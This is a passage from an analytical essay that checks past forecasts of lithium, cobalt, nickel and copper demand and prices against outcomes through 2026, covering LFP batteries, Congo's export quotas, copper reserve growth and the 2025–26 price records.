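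Their estimates depend on how strongly output responds to price. They estimated from past data that a 10% price rise increases lithium output by 16.9% within the same year, but copper output by only 3.5%. After 20 years, the increases are 25.5% for lithium and 7.5% for copper. In the net-zero scenario, the prices of lithium, cobalt and nickel rise by several hundred percent from 2020 levels and peak around 2030. Prices stay near historical peaks for roughly a decade. The price of copper rises much less, and under stated policies the prices of all four metals stay much closer to 2020 levels.

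Lithium did become extremely expensive, but much earlier and more briefly. According to the IEA, its price rose eightfold in 2021–22 and then fell by more than 80%. It fell partly because new mines opened quickly in Africa, China and South America, in line with the strong supply response that the IMF economists had estimated. The price then more than doubled between January 2025 and April 2026, to roughly three times its level before the boom.

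Nickel prices moved in the opposite direction from those in the net-zero scenario. A tonne cost about $13,800 in 2020 and $15,200 in 2025, a fall of around 11% after inflation. Indonesia more than doubled its mine output between 2021 and 2024, after banning exports of unprocessed ore and attracting Chinese companies to build smelters there. An estimate based on past prices could hardly have accounted for this expansion.

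Cobalt was cheaper at the start of 2025 than in 2020. Its price then rose by around 130% by April 2026, to about 40% above its 2020 level in real terms, but the IEA attributes the increase largely to Congo's export restrictions. Copper, which had the smallest increase in the net-zero scenario, has risen more steadily in practice. Its real price was about 30% higher in 2025 than in 2020, and it reached record highs in early 2026.

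These prices are evidence against using the net-zero scenario as a price forecast. Anyone who bought nickel in 2020 expecting battery demand to grow would have lost money in real terms by 2025, even though that demand grew very fast. The prices are only a partial test of the scenario itself, because the world has not followed that path and the projected peak is still several years away.

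## Lithium and cobalt: battery forecasts for 2025

Most published projections for battery metals run to 2030 or beyond, but two well-known forecasts were for 2025. The consultancy McKinsey published one in 2018, and the energy research company BloombergNEF published the other in 2019. Both put lithium demand far too low. McKinsey came much closer on cobalt, with an error of +4% to −20% depending on how one measures demand.

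### Lithium demand in 2025

McKinsey's *Lithium and cobalt* (2018) forecasts that demand will rise from 214,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate equivalent (LCE) in 2017 to 669,000 tonnes in 2025 in its base case, and to 893,000 tonnes in a more aggressive case. In early 2018, most lithium producers were more optimistic, expecting batteries alone to need 1 million tonnes by 2025. Lu and Frith disputed that figure in *Will the Real Lithium Demand Please Stand Up?* (2019), written for BloombergNEF. They forecast nearly 700,000 tonnes for batteries and about 300,000 for everything else, such as glass and lubricating grease.

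USGS estimates that the world used 263,000 tonnes of lithium in 2025, which converts to

263,000 × 5.32 ≈ 1.40 million tonnes LCE.

Batteries took 88% of this, or about 1.23 million tonnes.

| Forecast for 2025 | Forecast (thousand tonnes LCE) | Actual | Projection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, base case | 669 | 1,399 | −52% |
| McKinsey, aggressive case | 893 | 1,399 | −36% |
| BloombergNEF, all uses | about 1,000 | 1,399 | −29% |
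| BloombergNEF, batteries | nearly 700 | 1,231 | −43% |
| BloombergNEF, other uses | about 300 | 168 | +79% |
| Producers, batteries | 1,000 | 1,231 | −19% |

McKinsey's base case implied that demand would grow by 15% a year, but it grew by 26%. BloombergNEF's total looks more accurate than its battery forecast because it overestimated the other uses, which offset part of the battery error.

The producers came closest, although Lu and Frith had a good objection to their method. The producers' figure equalled the combined output of all the battery factories that companies planned to build, assuming they were fully used. Lu and Frith correctly predicted that many factories would stand partly idle because rival companies were building them to win the same customers. According to the Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026), factories could make 3.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) of vehicle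 cells a year by the end of 2025 but made only about 1.5 TWh. The producers' figure was still close partly because companies built far more factories than it implied, which offset the error of assuming they would all be fully used.

### Three figures for cobalt

McKinsey forecast that demand for refined cobalt would grow from 136,000 tonnes in 2017 to 222,000 in 2025, or to 272,000 in its aggressive case. The Cobalt Institute, an industry association, has published three figures for 2025, all from the data company Benchmark Mineral Intelligence.

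| Cobalt Institute figure for 2025 | Thousand tonnes | Error of base case | Error of aggressive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025, not adjusted for supply-chain lags | 213 | +4% | +28% |
| Mid-2026, adjusted for lags | 260 | −15% | +4% |
| Annual report, May 2026 | 276 | −20% | −1% |

The Cobalt Institute published the lowest figure before the year was over, so later revisions explain some of the difference. The rest depends on when one counts the metal. Cobalt passes from a refinery to a cathode maker, a cell factory and a carmaker before anyone buys the car, and this can take many months. In a growing market, factories are already buying for next year's larger sales. If the cobalt in finished goods grows at a rate *g* and manufacturers buy it *L* years ahead, then

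cobalt purchased = cobalt in goods sold × (1 + *g*)ᴸ.

With growth of 20% a year and a lead of six months, purchases are 9.5% higher than the amount in goods sold.

The real gap is larger. In the annual report, cobalt demand in 2025 was 169,000 tonnes for the batteries in products sold, 212,000 for cell factories and 234,000 for cathode makers. If demand was growing by 20% a year, cells would have to take about 15 months to reach final buyers for the delay alone to explain the difference between the first two figures. Factories were probably also building up stocks and losing some metal as scrap. The institute expects factory demand to exceed final use until 2034.

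The total of 276,000 tonnes consists of 212,000 for cell factories, about 56,000 for industrial uses such as jet engine alloys, and roughly 8,000 that seems to be government stockpiling. Leaving out stockpiling would close about half the gap with the 260,000 tonnes in the Cobalt Institute's *Quarterly Cobalt Market Update Overview 2026 2Q* (2026). Adding industrial uses to the cobalt in batteries in products sold, instead of to the cell factories' figure, gives 225,000 tonnes, almost exactly McKinsey's base case.

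McKinsey measured refined metal, which suggests that its forecast is best compared with the two higher figures, which count manufacturers' purchases. On that basis its base case was 15% to 20% too low, a much smaller error than in its lithium forecast. The higher figures are also more useful to a mining company, because it gets paid for what factories buy. The amount in products sold is a better measure of how much cobalt electric cars need, because purchases can include metal that factories stockpile and use later.

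### Cars, pack sizes, grid storage and metal per battery

McKinsey assumed that manufacturers would build 13 million electric vehicles in 2025 in its base case and 18 million in its aggressive case. They built nearly 22 million electric cars, according to the IEA, 69% more than in the base case. If McKinsey also counted ordinary hybrids, which the IEA leaves out, the gap is even larger.

Raising McKinsey's whole lithium forecast by 69% gives 1.13 million tonnes LCE. This overstates the effect of car sales, since part of the forecast was for other uses, but it still leaves at least 270,000 tonnes unexplained. Grid storage was large enough to account for that. The IEA's shares imply that storage took roughly 450 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries in 2025, compared with 1,200 GWh for vehicles. At the average amount of lithium purchased per kilowatt-hour, the storage batteries required about 335,000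 tonnes LCE. According to ESS News' *IEA* (2025), demand for stationary batteries had grown by more than 60% a year over the previous two years.

In BloombergNEF's forecast, Lu and Frith expected battery demand to pass 2,000 GWh by 2030 and to need about 1.62 million tonnes LCE, a material intensity of roughly 0.8 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. If they used the same ratio for 2025, their 700,000 tonnes would have supplied about 870 GWh.

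| Batteries in 2025 | BloombergNEF (implied) | Actual | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and storage (GWh) | 870 | 1,650 | 1.90 |
| Lithium bought per kWh (kg LCE) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Lithium for batteries (thousand tonnes LCE) | 700 | 1,231 | 1.76 |

The forecast intensity was nearly right, and almost all the error came from the number and size of the batteries. Battery demand grew by more than 35% in 2025. Another year at that rate would take it past the 2,000 GWh that BloombergNEF expected by 2030.

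As with cobalt, manufacturers bought more lithium than ended up in finished products. A battery contains about 0.53 kilograms LCE per kilowatt-hour, so those 1,650 GWh held about 880,000 tonnes. The other 350,000 tonnes went into phones and other devices, scrap, processing losses and stocks. BloombergNEF forecast purchases of lithium chemicals, so its forecast should be compared with the total amount bought.

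Higher sales of electric vehicles raised battery demand much more than larger batteries did. In 2023, larger packs caused about 5% of the growth in vehicle battery demand, according to the IEA's *Trends in electric vehicle batteries*. The Cobalt Institute counted 22% more electric vehicles and 30% more battery capacity in 2025, so capacity per vehicle rose by about 7%. The average pack in a fully electric car hardly changed in China or the European Union. Most of the increase came from electric trucks, bigger packs in plug-in hybrids and a shift towards fully electric models.

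The extra cars should have made McKinsey's cobalt forecast too low. If the whole 86,000-tonne increase it expected was for 13 million cars, then 22 million cars with the same cobalt content would have brought total demand to about 282,000 tonnes. If only half of the increase was for cars, the total would have been about 252,000 tonnes. Both totals are well above the lowest estimate of actual demand, 213,000 tonnes, which would mean that McKinsey expected too few cars and too much cobalt in each. But the highest estimate, 276,000 tonnes, falls between the two totals, so if it is correct, McKinsey may have made no error in cobalt per car.

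### How LFP displaced cobalt and nickel

The cathode, a battery's positive electrode, largely determines which metals the battery needs. For years most electric car batteries had NMC cathodes, which contain nickel, manganese and cobalt. The digits in their names give the proportions of these metals in that order, so NMC333 has equal parts, NMC622 has 20% cobalt and NMC811 has 10%. LFP cathodes are made of lithium, iron and phosphate.

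NMC333 cathodes were popular until 2015, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2023*. Wood Mackenzie's *Growth in electric vehicles to transform lithium and cobalt industries* reports that the price of cobalt rose by 109% during 2017 and averaged $80,875 a tonne in February 2018. High prices and public concern about cobalt mining led manufacturers to switch to cathodes with less cobalt and more nickel, first NMC622 and then NMC811, although NMC811 is harder to make. In 2022 the price of nickel peaked at twice its 2015–20 average, which gave manufacturers a reason to avoid both metals.

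Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries, which contain no cobalt, already existed. Researchers in the United States invented them in 1997, and others in Canada developed them further. A favourable patent agreement then allowed Chinese companies to mass-produce them in the 2010s, when nobody else did. The core patents expired in 2022.

The main drawback of LFP was its weight. Even the latest LFP cells store at most 205 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with 265 for NMC. Manufacturers narrowed this gap by redesigning the pack. A conventional pack groups its cells into modules, each with its own casing, whereas a cell-to-pack design leaves out the modules and fits more cells into the same space. Suppose cells make up 80% of the weight of an LFP pack built this way, but only 65% of a conventional NMC pack. The packs then store

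LFP: 205 × 0.80 = 164 watt-hours per kilogram
NMC: 265 × 0.65 = 172 watt-hours per kilogram.

The disadvantage shrinks from 23% to 5%. NMC packs can use the same design, but once an LFP car could go far enough, many buyers did not need the extra range. The Chinese carmaker BYD used half of all LFP car batteries in 2022, and Tesla used another 15%.

The table gives the share of LFP in electric vehicle batteries, mostly measured by capacity.

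| Year | IEA | Adamas Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | less than 10% | |
| 2022 | just under 30% | |
| 2023 | more than 40% | 32% |
| 2024 | nearly 50% | 40% |
| 2025 | more than 55% | |

The 2020 figure comes from the IEA's *Beyond NMC batteries*. It may be too low, because it implies a fourfold rise by 2023, whereas the agency had earlier described the 2023 share as "more than double" that of 2020. Adamas Intelligence's *LFP now commands 40% of the global EV battery market* covers only passenger vehicles. Electric trucks and buses mostly use LFP, which probably explains part of the difference. Both series show the same rapid rise.

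LFP kept gaining market share while its price advantage shrank. NMC batteries cost 50% more than LFP in 2021 but less than 25% more in 2023, because lithium had become expensive and LFP contains no other costly metal. By 2025 LFP packs were more than 40% cheaper per kilowatt-hour, though part of that gap exists because many of them are for grid storage, where weight matters less. Expensive cobalt gave manufacturers a reason to look for alternatives, but LFP could not have taken more than half the market without better packs and large-scale production in China.

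### The nickel and hydroxide forecasts

McKinsey's 2018 analysis *Metal mining constraints on the electric mobility horizon* forecast a radical shift from cobalt to nickel in batteries. That shift did occur among batteries that still contain cobalt. By 2025, roughly 80% of them, by capacity, had high-nickel cathodes with only 10% to 15% cobalt. But more than half of the vehicle market had moved to lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries, which contain neither cobalt nor nickel.

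Others also underestimated LFP. Andy Home reported in a late 2025 Reuters column that Macquarie Bank had raised its forecast of LFP's share in 2029 from 49% to 65%. The actual share had already passed 49%. Indonesia had kept expanding its nickel output, and much of the surplus went to London Metal Exchange warehouses, which held 338,900 tonnes of nickel. The nickel price fell below $15,000 a tonne that December.

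LFP needs about as much lithium as NMC, so it caused little error in forecasts of total lithium demand. But it changed which lithium compound battery makers wanted. High-nickel cathodes usually require lithium hydroxide, while LFP makers mostly use lithium carbonate. Lu and Frith expected high-nickel batteries to dominate, and forecast that by 2030 the battery industry would need nearly 1.4 million tonnes LCE of hydroxide and only 218,000 tonnes of carbonate. They warned of too little refining capacity for hydroxide by 2025 and too much for carbonate.

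According to IEA figures, LFP made up about two-thirds of all vehicle and storage batteries in 2025. Carbonate demand must already have far exceeded 218,000 tonnes LCE, since LFP batteries alone contained more than twice that. Hydroxide still sold for about 9% more per tonne than carbonate in China in November 2025, but this is weak evidence of a shortage because the two quotes were on different delivery terms. This mistake could have badly hurt a refinery built to make only hydroxide, even though total lithium demand was much higher than BloombergNEF had expected.

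### The lithium price cycle

By 2019 the lithium price was half its late-2017 level. Buyers and investors thought there was too much supply, and major producers were reconsidering their plans to expand. Then electric car sales more than doubled in 2021, to 6.75 million according to McKinsey, and demand for LFP batteries rose by over 170%. Lithium supply fell short of demand in both 2021 and 2022, even though output had grown by 180% since 2017.

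The next table gives USGS annual average prices. The lithium prices are adjusted for inflation. The cobalt prices are unadjusted London Metal Exchange cash prices from Ewing's *Cobalt* (2026).

| Year | Lithium carbonate ($ per tonne) | Cobalt ($ per pound) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11,700 | 23.17 |
| 2022 | 63,700 | 28.83 |
| 2023 | 39,000 | 15.48 |
| 2024 | 11,800 | 11.84 |
| 2025 | 9,000 | 15 |

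Companies had started or expanded mines during the boom, and the extra supply brought the price back down. In 2023 lithium supply exceeded demand by over 10%. The average price fell by 77% between 2023 and 2025, even though lithium use grew by nearly 60%. As with nickel, a buyer who had predicted that growth perfectly would still have lost most of their money.

A small imbalance between supply and demand can move the price a long way. Suppose buyers want 1.4 million tonnes LCE at the current price, but mines and refineries are ready to deliver 1.5 million. The surplus is 7% of demand. If each 10% fall in price closes the gap by only two percentage points in the short run, the price must fall by roughly 36%. If the demand forecast is unchanged but suppliers are ready to deliver only 1.3 million tonnes, the price must rise by about the same percentage.

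Lu and Frith underestimated both lithium demand and supply. They expected mines to have a capacity of 1.3 million tonnes LCE by 2025, but actual output was about 1.54 million. They were right that mined supply would exceed demand. Despite the surplus for the year as a whole, the price started to rise in the second half of 2025, though in early 2026 it was still about 70% below its 2022 peak. Storage demand had grown faster than buyers expected, stocks in China were low, and the battery maker CATL had suspended work at a large mine.

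The low prices of 2024 and early 2025 also discouraged new supply. Companies that specialise in lithium cut investment by around 40% in 2025, according to the IEA, just as demand was accelerating. Producers had also held back investment before the 2021 shortage. The cuts make a second shortage more likely later in the decade. It is not certain, because mines that opened during the last boom are still increasing output and high prices encourage companies to restart idle ones. The shortage would be of working mines and refineries, since lithium reserves are much larger than in 2020.

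### Congo's cobalt quotas

Cobalt's price fell for a similar reason. By 2024 it was about two-thirds below its February 2018 level, although demand had grown broadly as McKinsey expected. Companies mine most cobalt as a by-product of copper or nickel, so they kept producing it even when it was cheap. In 2024 supply exceeded demand by 48,000 tonnes. Cobalt hydroxide, the intermediate product that the Democratic Republic of the Congo exports, fell to about $5.60 a pound by February 2025.

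Congo taxes cobalt exports according to the market price, so cheap cobalt was costing the government revenue. On 22 February 2025 it banned all cobalt exports for four months, and in June it extended the ban for three more. From 16 October it allowed exports again, but only under quotas:

| Period | Basic quota (tonnes) | Strategic quota (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 18,125 | none |
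| 2026 | 87,000 | 9,600 |
| 2027 | 87,000 | 9,600 |

The full allowance of 96,600 tonnes a year is about 42% of the USGS estimate of Congo's 2025 mine production. The regulator divides the basic quota among companies according to their average output over the previous three years, which favours older mines over new ones. It controls the strategic quota itself. Exporters must pay a 10% royalty in advance and send samples for testing. The procedures were not ready in time, so Congo exported no cobalt under the quotas until 2026.

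World mine output of cobalt hardly changed in 2025. The market had a surplus of 19,000 tonnes if all of Congo's output is counted, but much of the cobalt was in Congolese warehouses. Counting only Congo's exports, the rest of the world was short by 96,000 tonnes, which buyers covered from stocks. During the year, cobalt hydroxide rose from $5.90 to $25.25 a pound and cobalt metal from $10.75 to $24.75. A forecaster with perfect figures for 2025 mine output and demand would have expected prices to stay low.

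The restrictions later reduced mining too. In mid-2026 the Cobalt Institute forecast that world output would fall from 267,000 tonnes in 2025 to 225,000 in 2026, mainly because Congolese mines were cutting production. Indonesia, the second-largest producer, could not make up the loss. Its plants need sulphur, most of which comes from the Middle East, and the Hormuz crisis had disrupted deliveries. Even so, weak demand from battery makers kept prices roughly level in the first half of the year, and some buyers switched to other raw materials.

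High prices may also drive customers away from Congolese cobalt in the long run, a risk that Home pointed out in 2025. The 2025 price rise added only about $300 to the cost of a car with a 60-kilowatt-hour battery and a nickel-based cathode, which contains roughly 10 kilograms of cobalt on average. But carmakers can avoid that cost, and the risk of another ban, by choosing LFP. The Cobalt Institute still expects demand to grow by 8% in 2026, but by only 2.5% in 2027.

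## Copper: repeated forecasts of shortage

Congo could push up the price of cobalt because it mines most of the world's supply. Copper mining is spread across more countries, and Chile, the largest producer, accounted for only 23% of output in 2025. Forecasts of copper shortage have mostly been about depletion, and more recently about mines opening too slowly. *Copper demand forecasts and predictions of future scarcity* (Hunt, Romero and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the depletion forecasts had failed because forecasters overestimated demand, wrongly assumed that reserves would stay the same, or both.

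### Testing models on past data

Hunt and colleagues examined nine models published between 1952 and 2018. They reran seven of them over their original periods and compared the results with actual demand. The other two were recent and projected future demand, so the researchers used backcasting, which meant starting each model in a past year and comparing its projections with what had happened since.

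Five of the seven older models overestimated demand. Four of the nine models, including both recent ones, treated reserves as a fixed stock. All four projected that copper would run out, whether their demand forecasts were too high or too low. The other five did not assess whether there would be enough copper. The researchers concluded that predictions of scarcity came mainly from the fixed-stock assumption and not necessarily from exaggerated demand.

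Four models are a small sample, and the result is partly arithmetic, since any fixed stock runs out if the test is long enough. But a simple backcast supports the conclusion. In 1970 the world had copper reserves of 276 million tonnes and mined 6.4 million tonnes, so the reserves would have lasted 43 years at that rate. The table shows when they would have run out at different growth rates.

| Assumed annual growth in output | Year the 1970 reserve runs out |
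|---|---|
| 0% | 2013 |
| 1% | 2006 |
| 2.5% | 2000 |
| 5% | 1994 |

Copper output grew by about 2.5% a year between 1970 and 2015, and by 2001 miners had extracted more than 276 million tonnes. Forecasts of exhaustion would have been wrong even if they had predicted demand perfectly.

*Reservas remanentes de cobre* (Bolaños Méndez, 2023), a thesis that Hunt supervised, tested a formula designed for fossil fuels on copper. The formula assumes that consumption will keep changing at the latest year's rate until the reserve is gone. In 1976, when copper consumption rose by 15%, the formula gave reserves 13 years. In 1990, when consumption fell by 2.6%, it gave them 64 years, although reserves had grown by only an eighth since 1976. It gave no answer for years when consumption fell by more than about 3%, because the reserve would never run out if consumption kept shrinking that fast.

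Bolaños Méndez also tried to predict the reserves themselves from price, consumption and world economic output. He fitted an equation to 80% of the data and used it to project the rest, with an average error of 7.5%. But the variables failed a statistical test the method depends on, and he concluded that the equation was not a sound basis for forecasting.

### How reserves grew

The next table uses Bolaños Méndez's figures up to 2015 and those of USGS for 2025.

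| Year | Reserves (million tonnes) | Mine output (million tonnes) | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 276 | 6.4 | 43 |
| 1980 | 319 | 7.8 | 41 |
| 1990 | 342 | 9.0 | 38 |
| 2000 | 418 | 13.2 | 32 |
| 2010 | 550 | 16.0 | 34 |
| 2015 | 700 | 19.1 | 37 |
| 2025 | 980 | 23 | 43 |

Estimates of past copper reserves vary. The US government's estimate for 2000, made at the time, was only 340 million tonnes, or 26 years of output.

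Miners extracted roughly 720 million tonnes of copper between 1970 and 2025, about 2.6 times the 1970 reserves. Companies added about two tonnes of reserves for every tonne mined, but not at a steady pace. From 1970 to 2000 reserves grew by 1.4% a year while output grew by 2.4%, so reserves covered fewer years of output. From 2000 to 2025 reserves grew by 3.5% a year. At the earlier rate, they would have reached only about 590 million tonnes in 2025. The real price of copper reached a low in 1999 and was three and a half times as high by 2011, which gave companies a strong reason to drill.

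A higher price also turns poorer rock into ore. The cut-off grade is the lowest copper content worth processing:

cut-off grade = cost of processing a tonne of rock ÷ (copper price × share of copper recovered).

If processing costs $15 per tonne of rock and recovers 85% of the copper, the cut-off grade is 0.29% at a copper price of $6,000 a tonne and 0.20% at $9,000. Larger trucks and mills also lower the cut-off by reducing the cost per tonne of rock. In many of the largest copper deposits, the grade declines gradually from rich ore to poorer rock, so a slightly lower cut-off can add a great deal of metal to reserves.

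Solvent extraction let miners use oxide ores from which the usual treatment recovers little copper. Miners pile up the ore and sprinkle it with dilute sulphuric acid, which dissolves the copper. They mix the liquid with an organic solvent that picks up copper and leaves most of the iron behind. Stronger acid then washes the copper out of the solvent, and an electric current deposits it as nearly pure metal, without smelting. The first commercial plant opened in Arizona in 1968, and the process now provides about a fifth of the world's mined copper.

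Exploration found new deposits and more ore around old ones. In 1981, geologists discovered Escondida in Chile, now the world's largest copper mine. The USGS estimates that known deposits held 1.5 billion tonnes of copper in 2015 and that undiscovered deposits hold another 3.5 billion. Subtracting output since 2015 leaves enough copper in the known deposits for 56 years at the current rate of mining, although some of it is too expensive to mine at present.

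### Poorer ore and fewer discoveries

In Chile the average grade of copper ore fell by about 30% over the fifteen years to 2021. A mine then has to dig and crush 43% more ore for each tonne of copper. If treating a tonne of ore takes 20 kilowatt-hours and recovers 90% of the metal, a tonne of copper takes about 2,200 kilowatt-hours at a grade of 1% and 3,700 at 0.6%. To offset a fall in grade from 1% to 0.6%, engineers would have to cut energy use per tonne of ore by 40%.

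Arndt and Philibert (2025), writing for the French Institute of International Relations, argue that better technology has made it possible to mine poorer deposits without using much more energy. This counters the claim that mining will soon need too much energy to support the energy transition. Energy use could still rise substantially at much lower ore grades unless engineers repeated the saving each time the grade fell by another 40%.

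A falling average grade can also mean that reserves are growing. Suppose a mine has 100 million tonnes of ore at 1% copper, and a higher price makes another 100 million tonnes at 0.4% worth mining. The average grade falls by 30% to 0.7%, but the copper in the reserve rises from 1 million to 1.4 million tonnes. In other cases, the grade falls because the better ore is running out. USGS reports that lower grades at several American mines reduced output in 2025.

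Water scarcity is a local problem in the dry mountains of northern and central Chile. According to S&P Global (2021), the mining company Antofagasta was building a plant to supply its Los Pelambres mine with 800 litres of desalinated seawater a second. Lifting a cubic metre of water by 3,000 metres takes at least 8 kilowatt-hours, and removing the salt takes another 3 or 4. If a tonne of copper requires 80 cubic metres, supplying the water takes roughly 1,000 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $100, or about 1% of the 2025 copper price. The plants and pipelines add to the cost, but a shortage of water is more likely to delay a mine than to make copper unaffordable.

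The evidence on discoveries is more worrying. Of 239 large copper deposits found between 1990 and 2023, companies found only 14 in the last ten years. Such counts always understate recent discoveries because establishing a deposit's size takes years of drilling. *Can ultimate recoverable resources (URRs) be assessed?* (2023) describes a 2006 warning by Robert Gordon, Thomas Graedel and a colleague that miners were extracting copper faster than explorers were finding it. Reserves have roughly doubled since then, largely because companies proved more ore in deposits they already knew about. Such growth depends on past discoveries, so it could slow if explorers keep finding so few new deposits.

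Some pessimistic models avoid the fixed-stock assumption. *Prey–Predator Long-Term Modeling of Copper Reserves, Production, Recycling, Price, and Cost* estimates the growth of reserves from past data instead of starting with a fixed total. In its business-as-usual scenario, mine output still peaks by mid-century, because reserves grow more slowly than before and technology can no longer offset rising costs. In *On the long-term sustainability of copper, zinc and lead supply*, Sverdrup, Olafsdottir and Ragnarsdottir also expect copper to become significantly more expensive but not physically scarce. Researchers at the Colorado School of Mines combined a peak model with estimates of how much copper is available at each cost. According to Ames Laboratory, their method puts the peak later than most recent assessments do.

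I find the forecasts of rising costs more credible than the exhaustion dates, but the cost forecasts depend on when reserve growth slows permanently. Reserve growth slowed for three decades before 2000 and then recovered.

### How to compute a supply gap

Most recent warnings concern the next ten or fifteen years, when the limit is the number of working mines. Forecasters often express the supply gap as a share of the copper that mines must provide after scrap:

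gap = (required mine output − expected mine output) ÷ required mine output.

Suppose buyers will want 32 million tonnes of copper in 2035 and scrap will supply 5 million, so mines must provide 27 million. If forecasters expect mines to produce 20.25 million, the gap is 6.75 million tonnes, or 25% of the mined copper needed.

The gap is the difference between two much larger numbers, so small errors in either one change it a lot. If demand turns out 5% lower, mine output 5% higher and scrap supply 10% higher, the gap shrinks to less than 15%.

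As with any supply gap, a higher price will have brought copper use into line with supply by 2035, so that year's statistics will not show the remaining shortfall. Scrap dealers will collect more copper, and power companies may postpone new lines, a real loss that the statistics will record only as lower copper use.

Something similar happened on a small scale in 2025. World mine output did not grow, but refineries produced 29 million tonnes of copper, up from 27.6 million in 2024. On these estimates, scrap and stocks of unrefined material must have supplied most of the increase, which a forecast based only on mine output would have missed.

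### Gaps forecast for years now past

In 2021 S&P Global calculated that falling output from operating copper mines and rising demand would leave a shortfall of 3.85 million tonnes in 2025. It added that the shortage "will not be observed". The calculation left out new mines, which could fill the gap. World mine output rose from about 21.2 million tonnes in 2021 to 23 million in 2025, even though new capacity also had to replace output lost at ageing mines. The shortfall would have equalled 17% of actual output in 2025. Yet the London copper price that year was about 12% lower in real terms than in 2021.

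*Codelco's tough copper supply task*, an article on Mining.com, quotes another S&P forecast that demand for refined copper would exceed production by a growing amount up to 2024, pushing up the price. The price rose by half between 2020 and 2021, but the deficits did not keep growing. The International Copper Study Group, an intergovernmental body, estimated deficits of roughly 400,000 tonnes in 2021 and 2022, a small one in 2023 and a surplus in 2024. By then the real price was about 15% below its 2021 average.

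In December 2023, investors were asking what had happened to the predicted price boom. Barcelo (2023) suggested in *Copper's Weakness Hides Demand*, for Morningstar, that it could be a good time to buy, with copper at about $3.75 a pound. The London price averaged $4.40 in 2025, 17% higher before adjusting for inflation, so the advice was sound, even though some previous forecasts had been too early.

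Longer-range forecasts of copper demand have already come down. S&P Global's *The Future of Copper* (2022) projected that demand would double by 2035, from about 25 million tonnes to 50 million. Steady growth at that rate would have brought demand to 29 million tonnes in 2024, but the IEA's figure for that year is 26.7 million. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) projects only 42 million tonnes by 2040, which is still more than the 39.5 million the IEA projected for that year in its net-zero scenario.

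S&P Global reported in July 2024 that the mining executive Robert Friedland had told a conference that 3% annual growth in the world economy would require mining more copper in the next 20 years than in all of history. If mine output grew by 3% a year from 23 million tonnes, it would total about 640 million tonnes over 20 years. USGS puts production up to 2015 at 600 million tonnes, and mines have produced more than 200 million since. The claim is therefore too high by about a quarter, even if copper use grows as fast as the economy, which it usually does not.

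### The acid shortage and the 2035 gap

In its 2026 outlook, the IEA reduced its projected copper gap for 2035 from around 30% to 25% because it expected more projects to open. *Acid test* (Els, 2026), published in The Northern Miner in July, reported that the IEA had also warned that year that the outlook for copper supply had "worsened considerably". The warning concerned a shortage of sulphuric acid caused by the conflict in the Middle East and a Chinese ban on acid exports.

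Mines that use solvent extraction often need several tonnes of sulphuric acid for each tonne of copper. Manufacturers make the acid by burning sulphur, which the Hormuz crisis had made scarce, or by capturing gases from metal smelters. China's export ban kept the acid from its many smelters at home. Chile imports large amounts of acid, and producers in Congo and Zambia also depend on it. Most of the world's copper mines instead send their ore to smelters, which produce acid and earn more when it is expensive.

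If acid shortages cut output from solvent extraction by 10%, the world would lose about 460,000 tonnes of copper a year, or 2% of mine output. That loss is enough to move the price in a tight market but far smaller than the gap forecast for 2035.

The IEA's two statements are compatible if they refer to different periods. The 2035 gap depends mainly on which mines companies build by then. The acid shortage reduces what existing mines can produce now, and it could end when shipping recovers or China lifts its ban. If the shortage lasted for years, some of the mines in the 2035 estimate would produce less than planned or never open, and the 25% estimate for the gap would be too low.

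### The record prices of 2025 and 2026

Copper on COMEX, the New York metals exchange, averaged a record $4.80 a pound in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. According to USGS, analysts attributed the increase mainly to uncertainty over US tariffs on copper. A comparison with London prices supports this explanation.

| Average price ($ per pound) | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMEX | 4.22 | 4.80 | 0.58 |
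| London Metal Exchange | 4.15 | 4.40 | 0.25 |
| Difference | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

More than half of the increase in New York was a premium over the London price. Traders expected a tariff to make imported copper more expensive, so they shipped metal to the United States before it took effect. US stocks of refined copper rose from 123,000 tonnes at the end of 2024 to 450,000 at the end of 2025. When the government exempted refined copper from its new tariff at the end of July 2025, the COMEX price fell by about a fifth in a day.

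The rise in London had more to do with supply. Indonesian mine output fell by 30% in 2025, partly because of a mudslide at the huge Grasberg mine in September, and Chilean output fell by 4%. Stockpiling in the United States also left less copper for buyers elsewhere. These were shortages of available metal, but neither the mudslide nor the tariff was a sign of depletion.

The 2025 record was also only nominal, since the 2011 average of about $4.00 a pound equals roughly $5.70 in 2025 dollars. London copper passed $13,000 a tonne ($5.90 a pound) for the first time in January 2026. This exceeded the inflation-adjusted 2011 average, but a brief peak is not comparable with a year's average.

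Data centres added to demand, but not enough to explain the record. One in Chicago used about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity. At that rate, 20 gigawatts of new data centres in a year would take 540,000 tonnes, less than 2% of the refined copper produced in 2025. S&P Global's estimate is higher, at about 1.1 million tonnes in 2025, or 4% of demand. Air conditioning, buildings and power grids in developing countries matter more to demand.

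Chile's government relies heavily on copper revenue and asks a committee of experts each year to estimate the average price over the next decade. The lowest estimate for 2027 to 2036 in Dipres' *Resultados del Comité Consultivo del Precio de Referencia del Cobre 2026* (2026) is $4.15 a pound in 2027 money. That is below the 2025 London average even before adjusting for inflation, so at least one expert expects high prices to lead to enough extra supply to bring them back down.

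## Rare earths, gallium and tungsten: shortage through export controls

China refines most of the world's rare earths, gallium and tungsten, so it can restrict other countries' supply. No single country has as much power over copper, because too many countries produce it. When China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, prices rose tenfold or more, then collapsed while the restrictions were still in force. Since 2023 it has controlled exports of many more metals, and this time several prices have stayed high outside China.

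### The rare-earth crisis of 2010–11

The rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Neodymium is used in the strongest permanent magnets, which go into cars, wind turbines and missiles. Adding a little dysprosium keeps these magnets working at high temperatures. China produced 97% of the world's rare earths in 2010, according to *China's Rare Earths Industry and its Role in the International Market* (Levkowitz and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2010), a briefing for a commission of the US Congress.

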